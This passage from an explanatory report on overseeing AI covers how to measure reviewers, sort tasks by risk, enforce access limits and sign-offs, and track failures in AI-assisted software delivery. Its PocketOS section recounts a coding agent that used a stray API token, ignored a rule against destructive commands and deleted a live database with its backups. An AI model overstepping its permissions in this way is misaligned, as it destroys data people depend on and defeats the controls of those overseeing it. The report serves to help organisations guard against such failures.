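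Managers can also compare how often reviewers with similar work override the AI. A reviewer who does so far less than the others may need help or may be signing off without reading. If all of them override almost nothing, the workload is a more likely cause. But managers should not set a target for overrides, because the easiest way to meet one is to change outputs that were fine.

#### Time per item

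A short approval time can prove that a review did not happen. People read about 240 words a minute, so a 600-word procedure takes two and a half minutes to read once, and someone who approved it in 11 seconds did not read it. The average approval time can hide such cases, so it is better to check individual approvals, including any burst of thirty in the last ten minutes of a shift.

A long review time is weak evidence of careful checking, since the reviewer may have left the document open while doing something else. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so requiring everyone to spend 10.8 minutes would not produce the same detection rate. The participants who succeeded also spent a larger share of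 their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so software that measures diligence by counting clicks would have rated them lower.

The organisation should repeat these measurements whenever it changes the model, because both the kinds of errors and their number will change. It should also repeat them from time to time even if nothing changes, since reviewers may lose skill. Having reviewers do some of the work without AI would show whether their skill is declining and give them practice.

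### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and made two criticisms. The first is that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly can't. The second is that an oversight requirement reassures people even when it doesn't work, so it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency avoid blame for the harm the algorithm does. Wilson and colleagues call the use of human oversight for false reassurance in companies and research papers "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

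An organisation can benefit legally from having an ineffective reviewer. Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under the EU's data-protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". If an organisation adds a person who approves everything, it can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated, and the people affected may lose protection they would have had without a reviewer. Regulators have anticipated this, and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office insists that the human input must be meaningful. This requirement would be easier to enforce if organisations had to report a value for d.

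One reply to Green is that bad oversight in past experiments doesn't show that good oversight is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues agree that current practice wears reviewers down, but propose remedies such as rotating staff, training them to notice fatigue, adding deliberate pauses and protecting time to practise the underlying skill. These are sensible, but an organisation that adopts them still has to measure whether d has gone up.

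Gaube and colleagues argue instead that oversight should not depend on one person at the end of the process. They would back up the person who checks individual outputs with systemic oversight, and they define effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm happens and how severe it is. Systemic oversight could reveal how often the factory's drafts fail to mention stored energy, but extra layers can also make each person feel that someone else is checking.

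Neither reply defeats Green's argument, because he did not propose removing human reviewers. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight they promise will work, before they start using it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agencies. An organisation that has measured e, d and f at its real workload, and found that review removes many more errors than it adds, can answer him. One that finds its reviewers catch 15% of the errors should decide what the AI may do as if hardly anyone were checking it.

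## Setting what the AI may do and naming who signs off

Once an organisation knows how well its reviewers perform, it can decide which tasks to give an AI and how closely a person should supervise each one. It then needs limits on the AI that still work when the reviewer is tired or absent, and a named person who answers for the result. It should name that person last, because sign-off does little good if the AI can delete the company's records before the signatory has seen anything.

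### Four questions about each task

The organisation can sort its tasks by asking four questions about each:

- How bad is the worst outcome?
- Can someone undo it?
- Would anyone notice in time?
- How long is there to decide?

The first question is how much harm the AI could do with the access it has, which may be far more than the task suggests. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was using the coding tool Claude Code to update a new website. Someone judging that task by its name alone would have called it harmless.

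A mistake is caught "in time" if someone can notice it and stop or reverse it before the damage becomes permanent. If a wrong price appears on a website at nine and customers start ordering at ten, a manager who checks at half past nine can still correct it in time. A deletion that takes a few seconds and leaves no copy happens too fast for anyone to catch in time.

| Answers | Arrangement |
|---|---|
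| The worst outcome is minor, or regular checks would find it while someone can still cheaply undo it | A person over the loop, who reviews results in bulk |
| The outcome could be serious, but someone watching would notice early enough to stop or reverse it | A person on the loop, who can step in |
| The outcome could be serious and hard to undo, and a competent person has time to check first | A person in the loop, who approves each output |
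| The outcome could be serious and hard to undo, and there is no time or nobody competent to check | No AI |

A "No AI" task can still be automated. For example, a factory press that must stop within a fraction of a second when a hand enters it needs an automatic device simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

### A refund, a database change and a lockout procedure

The three tasks below get quite different answers.

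| | Refund of up to $100 | Deleting old records from a live database | Drafting a lockout procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | The shop loses money or a customer goes unpaid | The company loses records its customers depend on | A worker loses an arm |
| Can someone undo it? | Mostly | Only with a working backup | No |
| Would anyone notice in time? | Customers report refusals but seldom overpayments | Within minutes if everything disappears, perhaps never if a few records do | Possibly not before the injury |
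| Time to decide | A day or so | Hours or days | Days, if the machine stays shut down |
| Arrangement | Over the loop | In the loop | In the loop, with a trial on the machine |

One wrong refund is trivial, but an agent can repeat the same mistake a thousand times overnight and lose $100,000. The shop can prevent this by having its payment system stop the agent's refunds at $5,000 a day and send the remaining requests to a person. Some customers will wait longer for their money on a busy day, but the shop will know the most it can lose before somebody checks the results in the morning.

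The database change is easier to supervise in parts. An agent can write the change and run it on a copy of the database without anyone's approval, since mistakes there do no harm. The person who approves the live run then sees what happened on the copy. If the change should have removed 1,200 old records but removed 1.2 million, the approver can spot the problem without reading any code. The database can also reject any single change that affects more than, say, 2,000 records. Adding an empty column is much easier to reverse than deleting records, so a person on the loop would be enough for that.

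A technician who knows the machine needs to try the lockout draft on it. If nobody at the factory understands pneumatics, it should not use the AI's draft, and should ask the machine's maker or a qualified contractor to write the procedure. A report by the US National Safety Council and the software company Wolters Kluwer Enablon similarly recommends AI for "decision support, rather than decision authority" in safety work generally, according to Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*.

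### How aviation grades a machine's authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems more formally, into three levels according to how much authority the human keeps. At level 1 the AI assists, for example by suggesting a route, and the human keeps full authority. At level 2 the human and the AI work as a team, and the AI can carry out some decisions itself while the human supervises. At level 3 the AI decides and acts largely alone, and in the most advanced category the human can't override it. EASA's 2024 guidance set out detailed expectations only for the first two levels.

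Grading an AI by its authority lets a regulator ask for more evidence the less power a human has to correct it. It also prevents a manufacturer from treating good performance as permission to act. For example, an AI might choose excellent routes in tests and still have no authority to change a route in flight.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong proposes that air taxi regulators and operators list the decisions a machine may make alone, those that need human confirmation, and emergency decisions that it may make alone but that people review afterwards. In Yi's example, waiting for approval might be the most dangerous option for an air taxi over a crowded city when a thunderstorm blocks its route, its communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters the same corridor.

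That case calls for an exception to the "no AI" row of the table, because a machine may be better than nothing when the outcome could be serious and nobody has time to decide. For example, Garmin's Autoland, a conventional automatic system for small aircraft that the US aviation regulator first certified in 2020, can choose an airport and land if the pilot is incapacitated. Autoland doesn't have to be as good as a healthy pilot, because the alternative is probably a crash. An organisation that wants to use this exception should define the emergency beforehand, since otherwise any rushed decision could qualify, and test the system under those conditions.

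Yi also asks whether a permission is still valid when the weather, the data or the software changes. A warehouse or hospital could apply this idea by giving each permission an expiry date and listing the changes that end it early.

### Limits that need nobody's attention

A rule in an AI's instructions, such as "never delete anything", is a weak limit because the AI may fail to follow it. A limit enforced by something outside the AI is much stronger.

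The principle of least access is to give the AI only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The refund agent needs to look up orders and send small payments, but not to change customers' addresses or read the payroll. The organisation also has to look for passwords and keys that the agent could find, because these extend its access even if nobody meant them to.

Test and live systems should have separate accounts and separate keys. If they share them, calling one system "test" protects nothing.

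Destructive actions should need confirmation through a channel the AI cannot use, such as a prompt on a manager's phone. The prompt should state what will be deleted, for example "1.2 million customer records", because a manager can learn very little from a code number. These requests must also be rare, or managers will approve them from habit. A delay is often better than a confirmation. If each deletion takes effect after two days, nobody has to approve it first, and someone can still cancel it.

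Backups should be stored where the AI has no permissions, and someone should regularly restore data from them, since a company that has never done so doesn't know whether its backups work.

These limits change the answers to the four questions. A tested backup makes a deletion reversible, a delay gives people time to notice a mistake, and a spending cap limits the worst possible loss. Together they reduce the blast radius, the damage one wrong action can do before someone stops it. Once the limits are in place, an organisation can sort its tasks again, and will often find that the AI can safely do more on its own.

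### Safety hardware in warehouses and factories

A mobile warehouse robot may use cameras and AI to choose its path, while a separate laser scanner monitors the area in front of it. If a person steps into that area, a safety circuit stops the wheels, whatever the navigation software commands. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for keeping the safety system separate from the navigation AI.

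One reason to keep steering separate from detecting people is that the two could otherwise fail together. If the same camera and software do both, the robot won't stop for a person the software fails to recognise. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is there, so it does not need to recognise anybody.

The other reason is that the reliability of a large neural network is harder to prove. The international standard for driverless industrial trucks generally requires the system that detects people to have less than about one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can estimate this rate for a scanner and a few relays from the known failure rates of the parts. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, so engineers would have to test it. To be 95% confident that it met the requirement, they would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340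 years of one robot running day and night. A fleet of a thousand robots could accumulate those hours in about four months, but the people working around them would be exposed to any failures, and the engineers could have to start again after a major software update.

Many scanners sweep a single flat plane near the floor, so they can miss a load that sticks out at chest height, and each site needs its own risk assessment. Stopping the motors is also unsafe for some machines, because a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone.

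The independent layer protects nobody if the organisation turns it off, as Uber did with the Volvo's own automatic braking in Tempe.

The lockout factory could fit a valve that shuts off the air supply and vents the air downstream when a worker locks it. The valve would not empty every cylinder on every machine, so the worker would still have to check. But on many machines it would make the missing step in the AI's draft much less dangerous, and it would work even if the supervisor was tired on Friday.

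### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of PocketOS's live database to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

An AI agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test software before customers use it. The agent ran in Cursor, a coding tool, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found a mismatch in some login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this, it needed an API token, which works like a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be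 used to delete data.

The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, and the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume, were apparently gone too.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

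Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published the reply as a confession. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had broken a rule against running destructive commands without a request. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for its behaviour whatever the real cause. It matters more that the deletion happened despite the explicit safety rules that Crane says PocketOS had written for the project. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

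Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway disputes part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that PocketOS's token had the widest possible access. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. By Railway's account, Crane was wrong about environments and projects. But none of the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists is limited to a single operation, such as changing domains, so Crane's complaint about operations still holds.

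Abdelwahab also confirms that deletions through Railway's API (the channel that programs use) took effect immediately, whereas customers had 48 hours to undo the same deletion made through its website. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API. It also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and it recovered PocketOS's lost data itself. Tom's Hardware reproduces Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery, so the loss, which had looked permanent on Saturday, lasted about three days.

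Several limits were missing, and any one of them would probably have prevented the crisis:

- **Least access.** The agent could read a token that its job did not require. PocketOS presumably needed the token for its live domains, so even a narrower one might have been dangerous in that file.
- **Separation.** An agent working in staging could reach the live database.
- **Confirmation or delay.** Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample.
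- **Backups out of reach.** PocketOS had no recent copy that it could restore by itself.

PocketOS and Railway share the responsibility for these gaps. The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, criticises PocketOS for storing the token in its code. That criticism is fair, although Crane says the company would never have kept the token if anyone had known what it could do. Railway built a system in which a mistake with one token could delete both a customer's data and its backups.

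Crane also blames Cursor. Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but in December 2025 an employee had acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what agents do.

Crane wants vendors to require confirmation for destructive actions, limit tokens, store backups separately, publish recovery times and enforce safety rules outside the prompt. These are good demands, but Crane's suggestion of typing the volume's name as confirmation is weak, because an agent that can find a volume's identification number can probably type its name. A text message to a person is a better safeguard.

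Railway's new delay is an improvement. The predefined tools in Railway's newer connection for AI agents limit which actions an agent can take, but the agent can still take a permitted action on the wrong project. Abdelwahab therefore overstates what these tools do by writing that they make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

### The missing Swedish TV season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series (summarised in Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). Unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edit, and that the agent had erased the whole project beyond recovery. Many hundreds of days of work were lost. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

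TV4's explanation changed within about two days. Its press officer first said Mastiff had reported a "technical failure". The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said the cause was still unclear but questioned whether an agent had acted independently. Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, reports that TV4 later told *Aftonbladet* its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at the production company and "not AI". Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, also reports a finding of human error with no AI involved.

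TV4 has a stake in this, since the series was its own. "The human factor" could also mean that somebody gave an agent too much access, although "not AI" seems to rule that out. Still, an investigation that a broadcaster stands behind is better evidence than unnamed sources, and nobody should count this as an AI accident without new evidence. Gil mentions other deletions that users have blamed on agents, including that of a Brazilian developer's live database in July 2026.

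A working backup would have limited the damage, whoever or whatever deleted the edit. Lindqvist called the backup's failure the big problem. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to recut everything. If an agent was involved, Mastiff had also given it permission to delete finished work, which few editing tasks require.

### Choosing the person who signs

After setting the limits, the organisation should name the person who answers for each task. The Safety Mag's *The AI Already at Work in Canadian Workplaces* argues for doing this before anything goes wrong. Dave Vellante and Krista Case, in SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), want companies that use agents to settle which actions each party may take, who may halt them, who holds the evidence afterwards and who bears the cost. The organisation can settle the first three in a sign-off record, but who pays depends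 mostly on the law and the contracts.

It is often better to have two people sign off than one. In the lockout factory, a technician would sign that the procedure works on a particular machine. The plant manager would sign for the arrangement, including the decision to use AI for these drafts, the choice of reviewer and the number of drafts per week. If an agent acts without approval for each action, no reviewer signs for each output, so only the manager signs.

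The technician needs the machine's current air diagram and, ideally, a list of the errors that earlier reviews found in AI drafts.

The company should put in writing, in advance, that the technician can refuse a draft and keep the machine shut down even if production is late. Otherwise, the technician will have to argue for this on the shop floor each time and will eventually be overruled.

The manager should also limit the number of drafts to what the reviewer has time to check. If the technician has time for ten proper trials a week, the eleventh draft waits unless the manager finds another technician or more hours.

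A technician who signs off should record what they checked and what they did not, such as the electrical drawings. An entry like "I followed every step on press 4 on 3 March, and the gauge read zero before I opened the guard" lets the next worker know what they can rely on, which "Approved" alone would not do. The approval should lapse when somebody changes the machine.

### What 514 workers reported

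Few workplaces seem to have decided who answers for an AI's error. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, an American company that sells safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for an error in AI-assisted safety content. Of the 399 who had a view on how their workplace produced safety documents, 51% said it used generative AI to help write them. By contrast, more than 80% of respondents in a separate National Safety Council report thought their organisation was mostly or fully ready to deploy AI.

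Among company leaders, 74% said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Herbert Post, a vice-president at TRADESAFE, suggests that leaders may believe a check exists that workers do not see. This could explain the frontline workers' answers, but it is harder to apply to safety professionals, who would normally do the check or know who does. However, the groups may have worked for different companies, so the gap doesn't prove that leaders were wrong about their own.

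Thirty-six percent of respondents said they had come across an AI-written safety document that was out of date, too vague or missing a hazard. One in five reported a bad outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss, and 3% reported a serious injury. Workers reported these outcomes themselves, and nobody investigated whether the AI caused them. Tilo gives no comparable figure for documents people wrote without AI, which also contain mistakes. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in concern about lockout safety, so its figures are more useful as a reason to look for these errors than as an estimate of how common they are.

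TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment within the survey, randomly showing respondents one of three versions of a faulty safety procedure and asking whom they blamed.

| Who produced the procedure | Share blaming company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
| A person | 49% |
| AI, followed by a review | 39% |

In the version without review, which led to a serious injury, only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. If the three groups were about equal in size (some 171 people each), the 17-point difference between the two AI versions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human-written procedure could easily be chance. Tilo does not report who received the rest of the blame when the draft was reviewed, but the reviewer is an obvious candidate.

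### Is the signatory just a scapegoat?

A critic could object that naming a signatory merely chooses the scapegoat in advance, and TRADESAFE's experiment gives this objection some support. If a review moves blame away from a company's leaders, they have a reason to want a reviewer's name on the document even if the reviewer can't review it properly. The temptation is greatest when the AI produces more than anyone could read, because signing then takes much less work than checking.

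Leaving the sign-off space blank does not protect anyone. After an accident, people will still look for somebody to blame, and senior managers will have more influence than the technician over who is blamed. Someone who knows in advance that they will be held accountable can ask for training, demand more time or turn down the role. A company that punishes them for asking shows that it wanted the signature so it would have someone to blame.

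The difference lies in what the signatory can change before the accident. A fair arrangement gives them the knowledge, time and power that would make it reasonable to blame them, and holds a manager responsible if any of these are missing. It also limits the signatory's responsibility to what they agreed to check. The technician who tested press 4 should not answer for a drawing that engineering failed to update, unless the test should have revealed the mistake.

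The override rate can help tell a real signatory from a scapegoat. If a factory has approved 500 AI drafts without refusing or correcting any, while an independent check keeps finding errors in them, the signature is probably a formality. An auditor could also ask the technician to describe the last refusal and what happened afterwards. If a manager then found somebody else to sign, the technician never had the power to refuse.

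Some tasks happen too fast for anyone to review, so naming a reviewer for them would be misleading. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds. Whoever allowed an agent like that to run where it could find the token should answer for what it does. In a small company this may be the same person who typed the request, but signing for the agent's access would at least give them a reason to search the files for stray tokens first.

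## Measuring what faster adoption does to safety

An organisation can only tell whether its limits and sign-offs work if it knows how often things went wrong before it adopted the AI. It should start counting incidents and near misses several months beforehand and keep the same definitions afterwards. If a factory starts recording near misses in the week the AI arrives, its records will show a rise from zero whether or not the AI caused any of them.

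The count also has to run long enough. DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that studies how companies build and release software, published a report in May 2026 on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months before output climbs. An eight-week trial might therefore mostly measure people learning to use the tool.

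### What to count

Software teams have the most widely used definitions. The entries below for change failure rate, rework rate and recovery time follow DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025).

| Measure | What it covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate | Releases that need immediate repair, as a share of all releases | Splitting one release into four can lower it without preventing any failure |
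| Incidents per change | All incidents, divided by the number of changes | It includes incidents that no change caused, such as a power cut |
| Incidents per month | All incidents in the month | It can rise just because the organisation does more work |
| Rework rate | Unplanned releases in response to an incident, as a share of all releases | A team can improve it by holding repairs back for the next planned release |
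| Recovery time | Time from a failed release to normal service | The average falls if a team adds many trivial failures |
| Near misses | Reported events that could have caused harm | More reports may only mean that staff are more willing to speak up |
| Injuries | Injuries per hour worked | One site has too few for a quick comparison |
| Unreviewed share | Outputs released without any review, as a share of all outputs | It leaves out approvals that nobody read |

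DORA added the rework rate in 2024. *DORA 2025* (2025), by RedMonk, an analyst firm that has Google as a client, explains that rework was added as a second indicator of instability because the change failure rate had behaved differently from DORA's other measures. DORA also moved recovery time into its measure of speed, so a team that repairs its failures faster now scores better on speed but no better on stability.

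Injuries are the most important of these measures but the hardest to use, because they are rare. Suppose a factory usually has four injuries a year and has only two in the year after it adopts AI. Even if the risk hasn't changed, the factory would have two or fewer in about one year out of four. Near misses are much more frequent, so they can give an earlier warning, but only where people report them. Staff who expect a reprimand will stop reporting near misses, even if the danger is the same.

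The organisation also needs to record how bad each incident was. Otherwise a typo on a help page counts the same as a deleted database.

### When the rate falls and the count rises

Suppose a software team triples its output with AI and also becomes more careful.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 100 | 300 |
| Change failure rate | 5% | 3% |
| Failures a month | 5 | 9 |
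| Average recovery time | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total disruption a month | 5 hours | 6 hours |

A smaller share of the team's changes fail, and the team recovers faster, but its customers have an extra hour of disruption each month. The number of failures is the number of changes multiplied by the failure rate, so when changes triple, the rate has to fall below a third of its old level, or about 1.7% here, for customers to have fewer failures than before.

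The failure rate can also rise while the number of failures falls. If the team stops routine releases and makes only 40 urgent changes, of which 10% fail, its failure rate doubles but it has four failures instead of five.

An engineer who wants to know whether the code is getting worse should look at the failure rate. Someone responsible for patients or customers should look mainly at the number and severity of failures, because the people harmed by a failure don't benefit from the changes that went well. A manager who reports only the rate, or only the number and severity, can make almost any adoption look good or bad.

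### DORA's survey

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals around the world in June and July 2025, and 90% used AI at work. It compared respondents who were alike in their traits, workplaces and processes but differed in how much they had adopted AI. Those with higher adoption reported faster software delivery and better code. They also reported more instability, which combines the change failure rate and the rework rate.

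In its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput (the speed and volume of delivery) and 7.2% more instability. In 2025, the relationship with throughput turned positive, but adoption was still associated with more instability. The 2025 effects are modest, at around 0.2 standard deviations or less. Because they are in different units, they can't be compared with the 7.2% to judge whether the problem has grown. DORA does not seem to have published a newer annual survey as of early December 2026.

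DORA found no sign that unstable delivery did less damage among heavier users of AI. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing the argument that faster, less stable delivery is acceptable because teams can now repair their mistakes so quickly that users hardly suffer.

These are all self-reports, and RedMonk doubts that developers can accurately judge how well a whole product or team is doing. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, which DORA cites, AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, but the developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

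DORA's scale for AI adoption combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a problem, and how much they trust its output. Someone who uses AI all day but distrusts it therefore scores lower than an equally heavy user who trusts it. The link between adoption and instability might come partly from trust, since people who trust the output may check it less.

### Records from 22,000 developers

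Telemetry, the records that software tools produce automatically, avoids the problem of memory. Faros, which sells analytics software to engineering departments, has two years of it from 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives its 2026 results:

- incidents per merged change (a change that a team has accepted into its shared code) rose by 242.7%
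- bugs per developer rose by 54%
- the median time a change spent in review rose by 441%
- the size of a change rose by 51.3%
- changes merged per developer rose by 16.2%

A rise of 242.7% means about 3.4 times as many incidents per change. Each developer also merged more changes, so incidents per developer roughly quadrupled. How serious this is depends on the starting rate. A rise from 1 to 3.4 incidents per thousand changes is much less serious than a rise from 50 to about 170.

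The figure divides all incidents by all changes, so it includes incidents that had other causes. Faros therefore goes too far in interpreting it as the probability that a change will cause an incident. The figure could also rise because better monitoring reveals incidents that a company would previously have missed.

Faros also reports that 31% more changes are merging with no review. That figure is the increase in unreviewed changes, not their share of all changes. If it refers to unreviewed changes per developer, the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%, because total changes per developer also grew.

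Comparisons between Faros's two annual reports are weaker evidence than the results within each. Bugs per developer rose 9% in the 2025 data and 54% in the 2026 data, which Faros describes as an acceleration. But growth in the size of changes fell from 154% to 51.3%, which Faros attributes to a different mix of companies. That difference could also explain some of the apparent acceleration in bugs.

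Some websites credit Faros's numbers to DORA. For example, Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* presents two of Faros's 2025 results, 21% more tasks and 98% more merged changes, as DORA's findings. The 242.7% figure is easy to misattribute in the same way because it appears in an article about DORA's report, but DORA surveyed people and did not measure incidents per change.

### Signs of recovery in August 2026

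More recent data from CircleCI, whose software automatically builds and tests code changes, is more encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, summarises more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. At the start of the year, developers were struggling with oversized changes and broken builds. By August, the success rate on the main branch (the shared version of the code that teams release from) had recovered from a five-year low. Teams were repairing a broken main branch sooner, even though they were running more checks.

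But most teams were not delivering faster. Activity on feature branches, the separate copies of the code where developers work on unfinished changes, had grown 40% since the first quarter, compared with 17% on the main branch. The typical main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, as it had in the second quarter.

CircleCI and Faros can both be right because they measure different stages. A failed test run usually means the tests caught a fault before customers saw it, whereas Faros counts incidents in live systems. A team could raise its success rate on CircleCI by deleting its hardest tests, although the increase in checks suggests this isn't the main reason for the recovery. The recovery is a good sign for how teams handle broken code, but it can't show that fewer faults are reaching users.

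DX, another company that sells measurement software, found mixed results in the second quarter of 2026. Its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covers more than 500 organisations, most of which already invest in measuring their developers' work. In *AI in engineering*, a podcast about the results, DX's researchers say that change failure rates had become more volatile but had not all moved in the same direction. Some organisations were doing well while others had more failures, so an average across all of them would hide the difference.

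DX also found that developers had become more comfortable modifying code but less confident that their changes wouldn't break something, though the two had usually moved together. AI may make unfamiliar code easier to change without making the consequences easier to foresee, which would be a good reason to ask about comfort and confidence separately.

### What broke at Spotify

Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled as its developers took up AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company runs nearly 3,000 live services. In September 2026 Tyson Singer, its head of technology, described where quality had suffered. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, he blames the pace of change inside and outside the company and argues that poor AI-written code was not among the main problems.

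On 24 June, podcast episodes that normally appeared on Spotify within minutes took hours. A scheduled batch job was competing with new episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased the power each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut the system's capacity by about 10%. Some failures could go unnoticed for hours because they triggered no alert. Spotify has since added monitoring of the whole process, fixed the scheduler, increased capacity and given batch jobs a lower priority.

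In another case, an automated upgrade of a software component at Spotify passed every check and then failed in live use. Spotify had automated changes across its services for years before it gave more complex ones to AI agents, so a language model may not have been involved. The company is strengthening its checks and its ability to reverse changes. It also now schedules automated changes during the working hours of the team that owns the service, so that someone who understands it is there if it breaks.

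AI contributed indirectly to a third problem. When one of Spotify's data regions fails, the company moves the traffic to another. Demand for AI has made spare computing capacity scarce across the industry, and some of these moves in 2026 didn't have enough, so listeners noticed failures that would once have been trivial. After an incident in May, Spotify doubled its reserved capacity at the edge of its network, and it was still working on ways to move traffic between regions gradually. A study comparing AI-written code with human-written code would not measure this effect.

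The mobile app declined more slowly, with each release looking healthy while small faults accumulated. Spotify's blog for Confidence, its product for testing changes on users, gives the example of a 0.2% drop in a measure that nobody is watching. Fifty such drops add up to a loss of nearly 10%, and an alarm set at 1% would miss them all. A company that makes changes faster therefore needs to compare its product with the version from six months ago as well as last week's.

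Singer is describing failures at his own company and has an interest in presenting them as solved or nearly solved. *The Pulse*, a technology newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, had already announced that its author would stop publishing video episodes on Spotify after repeated processing failures. In July, Spotify had acknowledged two months of reliability problems for podcast creators. These accounts explain how failures reached people, but determining whether each change had become riskier would require counts from before and after.

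### Did AI cause the failures?

Companies that adopt AI quickly may differ from others in ways that also cause failures. A start-up rushing to release before a competitor, for example, might adopt AI quickly and also skip tests. DORA tries to allow for such differences by comparing similar respondents, but it can only adjust for what it asked about, and it surveyed people at a single point in time. In 2025 it began calling its results comparisons instead of "effects", which is more accurate.

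DX also no longer has a real control group of developers who don't use AI. In DX's records, 95% of developers use it, and some of the remaining 5% merge AI-generated code. By DX's count, AI wrote 52.7% of code in the second quarter of 2026, up from 24% two quarters earlier.

Labelling individual changes doesn't solve this, because companies often don't know which ones AI made. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, reports on a survey by the software company JetBrains in which teams named this as a concern. Wrong labels can hide a real difference in failure rates. If half of the changes labelled "human" came from an AI, the measured rates for the two groups will be closer than the true rates.

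Change size also complicates the measurement, because larger changes have more room for mistakes and are harder to review, so they tend to fail more often whoever writes them. The average change in DX's data grew from 42 to 72 lines. If each line carries the same risk as before, that growth alone would cause about 70% more failures per change. DX has not yet tested how much of the increase in failures at some companies is due to larger changes.

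The same assumption, that risk per line is constant, can't explain all of Faros's result. Its changes grew by 51.3%, which would lead to about 51% more incidents per change, but Faros found 242.7% more. Incidents per line would still have more than doubled. This calculation is crude, since risk may grow faster than size when reviewers give up on very long changes.

Whether to adjust for the size of a change depends on the question being asked. To find out if AI writes worse code than people, a researcher should compare changes of the same size. A company deciding whether to adopt AI should not adjust for size, because if AI leads its developers to submit larger changes, the extra failures are a consequence of adopting AI.

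Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Faros and DX sell ways of measuring the problem, and CircleCI sells automated testing, one of the remedies. Google sells AI tools, so it benefits if people attribute bad results to the customer's organisation. These interests don't make the data wrong, and Google published findings about instability that are awkward for a seller of AI. But independent researchers have contributed very little of the evidence on failures. The DX podcast mentions research at Microsoft that found AI use caused an increase in the number of merged changes, but that finding is about speed and doesn't show what causes the failures.

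A large organisation can get better evidence by staggering its own adoption. Suppose it has 20 similar teams and randomly chooses ten to get the AI in January, while the other ten wait until April. If each team makes 100 changes a month and about 5% fail, the waiting group will have around 150 failures by the end of March. If the AI group has 190, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the failures are largely independent. The hardest part may be keeping the waiting teams off the AI for those three months.

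### Does AI amplify what is already there?

DORA attributes the mixed results to AI amplifying an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to Harvey and DeBellis (2025), in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, AI increases the number of changes, which leads to instability unless a team has strong automated tests, good version control and quick feedback.

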